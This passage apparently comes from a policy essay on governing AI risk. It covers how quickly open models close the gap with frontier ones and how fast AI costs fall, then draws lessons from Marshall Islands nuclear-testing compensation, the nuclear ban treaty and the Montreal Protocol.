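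These figures show no clear trend, partly because the tests differ. AISI, which used similar tests over time, found that the gap in hacking was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. The true gap may be longer than most of these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train their models to answer. Companies may also have better models they have not released, as Raschka acknowledges. But even the longest of these estimates is less than a year.

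The cost of using a given capability is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for about 0.04 cents a question.

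Other methods show a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about half in a year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models generate much more text while working out an answer, which cancels the savings. Both results can be right if people who always buy the newest model pay as much as before, while those who need only an older level of performance, such as a criminal for whom last year's hacking skills are enough, pay far less.

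These are the costs of running models, but building a new frontier model is still extremely expensive. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if present trends continue, which only a few companies could afford. Belfield also warns that the case for controlling chips would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. If a system costs $1 billion to build today and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, building it would cost about $37 million after three years, which many companies and some criminal groups could pay.

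Frontier systems may therefore stay with a few companies while each particular capability spreads. If only the newest systems can cause a catastrophe, governments can keep watching those companies. But if some fixed level of skill in designing viruses is enough, everyone who downloads a model above that level becomes a possible source. Hacking is an early example. In a test by Epoch AI, the downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

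If a thousand groups each had a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of them would cause it would be about 9.5%. AI risk would then have many sources, as climate change does, but even if 999 of the groups stopped, the last could still cause the catastrophe.

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar models become freely available. Governments could also use that time to test a downloadable model before its release, while they can still prevent copying. But the US government's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover downloadable ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

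### Nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it governed at the time. The largest, in 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached inhabited atolls. Islanders lost their homes and many became ill. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Deal on Nuclear Testing Impacts* describes the Runit Dome, a waste dump on Enewetak Atoll that is still leaking. The surrounding lagoon contains about a hundred times as much plutonium as the dome.

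Responsibility was clear, unlike in climate claims, but the Marshall Islanders still received little of what a tribunal later awarded them. In the 1980s they sued the United States in American courts for more than $5 billion over its nuclear tests. An agreement between the two governments then ended the lawsuits. The United States put $150 million into a fund in 1986 and was released from all further claims over the tests. The *Section 177 Agreement*, which contained the terms, set a target of at least $18 million a year in earnings for the fund.

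The agreement also created the Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide what the damage was worth. The tribunal awarded more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, according to Briscoe (2025). It awarded $563,315,500 to the people of Bikini alone. If the fund had earned $18 million a year and spent all of it on the property awards, paying them would have taken about 128 years.

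The money ran out by 2009. Space War's *Marshalls nuclear compensation fund runs out of money* reports that about $121,000 remained when the tribunal halted payments. The tribunal still owed more than $23 million for injuries and $2.2 billion for land damage and clean-up. In 2000, the islanders had asked Congress for more under a clause that allowed such requests if the original sum proved manifestly inadequate, but Congress did not grant the request. The United States maintains it has already paid "full and final" compensation, the NZ Herald reports.

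In 2023 the two countries signed new agreements that included a $700 million trust fund. The islands' chief negotiator, Phillip Muller, wanted to use it for people harmed by American nuclear and other military activities, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023). The United States wanted to keep its military rights in the islands while competing with China for influence in the Pacific, which probably helped the islanders more than the tribunal's unpaid awards did. A small country would have less to bargain with if it had nothing that the countries building AI needed.

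#### The court case and the ban treaty

In 2014 the Marshall Islands took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice. It asked the Court to order them to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and did not ask for money. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the claims against the other six, including the United States, did not proceed. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases because it found that the Marshall Islands had not had a legal dispute with those states before suing them. The judges in the British case split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. A country that might sue over AI should therefore send a formal written complaint first.

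In July 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons voted for a treaty that bans its members from developing, testing, possessing or using them. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty also requires members to help victims and clean up contaminated land, and it places the first duty on the country where the victims live. The Marshall Islands voted for the treaty but had not signed it by the end of 2024, partly because of concerns about that arrangement. A similar treaty on AI might make dangerous projects less respectable even if the countries that host them stayed out.

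A much smaller agreement did more to reduce fallout. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, after less than two weeks of final talks. Their citizens were afraid of fallout in milk, and each government could continue testing underground. France and China refused to join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Countries that develop AI might act just as fast if their own voters felt endangered, but they would probably also look for a less visible way to continue the same work.

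Nuclear testing resembles AI in its military rivalry, its secrecy and the small number of governments involved. The most useful warning for vulnerable countries is the Marshall Islands' settlement, in which the country accepted a fixed sum and gave up further claims before the tribunal had assessed the damage, which turned out to be many times that sum.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. A few dozen companies made nearly all of these gases, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. Countries have since stopped making almost all CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering.

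The chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods attributes this success largely to the treaty's incentives. Members restrict trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so countries that refuse to join lose suppliers and customers. Since 1990 rich members have also paid developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying. This was in their own interest, because ozone loss is greatest near the poles and most harmful to people with pale skin, and because factories might otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

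The ozone fund differs from the loss and damage fund in two ways. Rich countries pay into it according to the United Nations scale of contributions, which has raised more than $4 billion. Rich and developing countries also have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it, so countries that pay more do not get more votes. Developer countries could pay for AI testing and inspectors in vulnerable countries in the same way, and this would protect them as well.

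Anomaly thinks that incentives are only part of the explanation. Governments could agree to strict rules on CFCs because substitutes were fairly cheap, whereas giving up fossil fuels would have cost much more, especially for poor people. This makes the treaty very hard to copy for frontier AI, which has no substitute that offers all of its benefits without the danger. A hospital can read scans with a narrow system, but a company that wants an agent to do all the work of its accounts department has no equally safe alternative. DuPont could also sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs, while an AI developer would expect to profit from strict rules only if it could meet them more easily than its competitors.

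The trade restrictions would be easier to copy, through a chip agreement like the one Belfield proposes. Such an agreement would put pressure on a Gulf state that wanted to host American developers, but it would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or on China, which is learning to make its own.

Scientists can also detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that the level of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than it should. Within a year they had traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Nobody can detect a secret training run that way, so an AI treaty would depend much more on inspections and on reports from people inside the companies.

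The ozone treaty's revision process would suit AI well. The 1987 version required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs, but governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate them and in 1992 brought the deadline forward. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich members and most developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without new ratification. An AI treaty with the same rule could adjust its capability limits within months of a dangerous new result, and two countries alone could not block the change.
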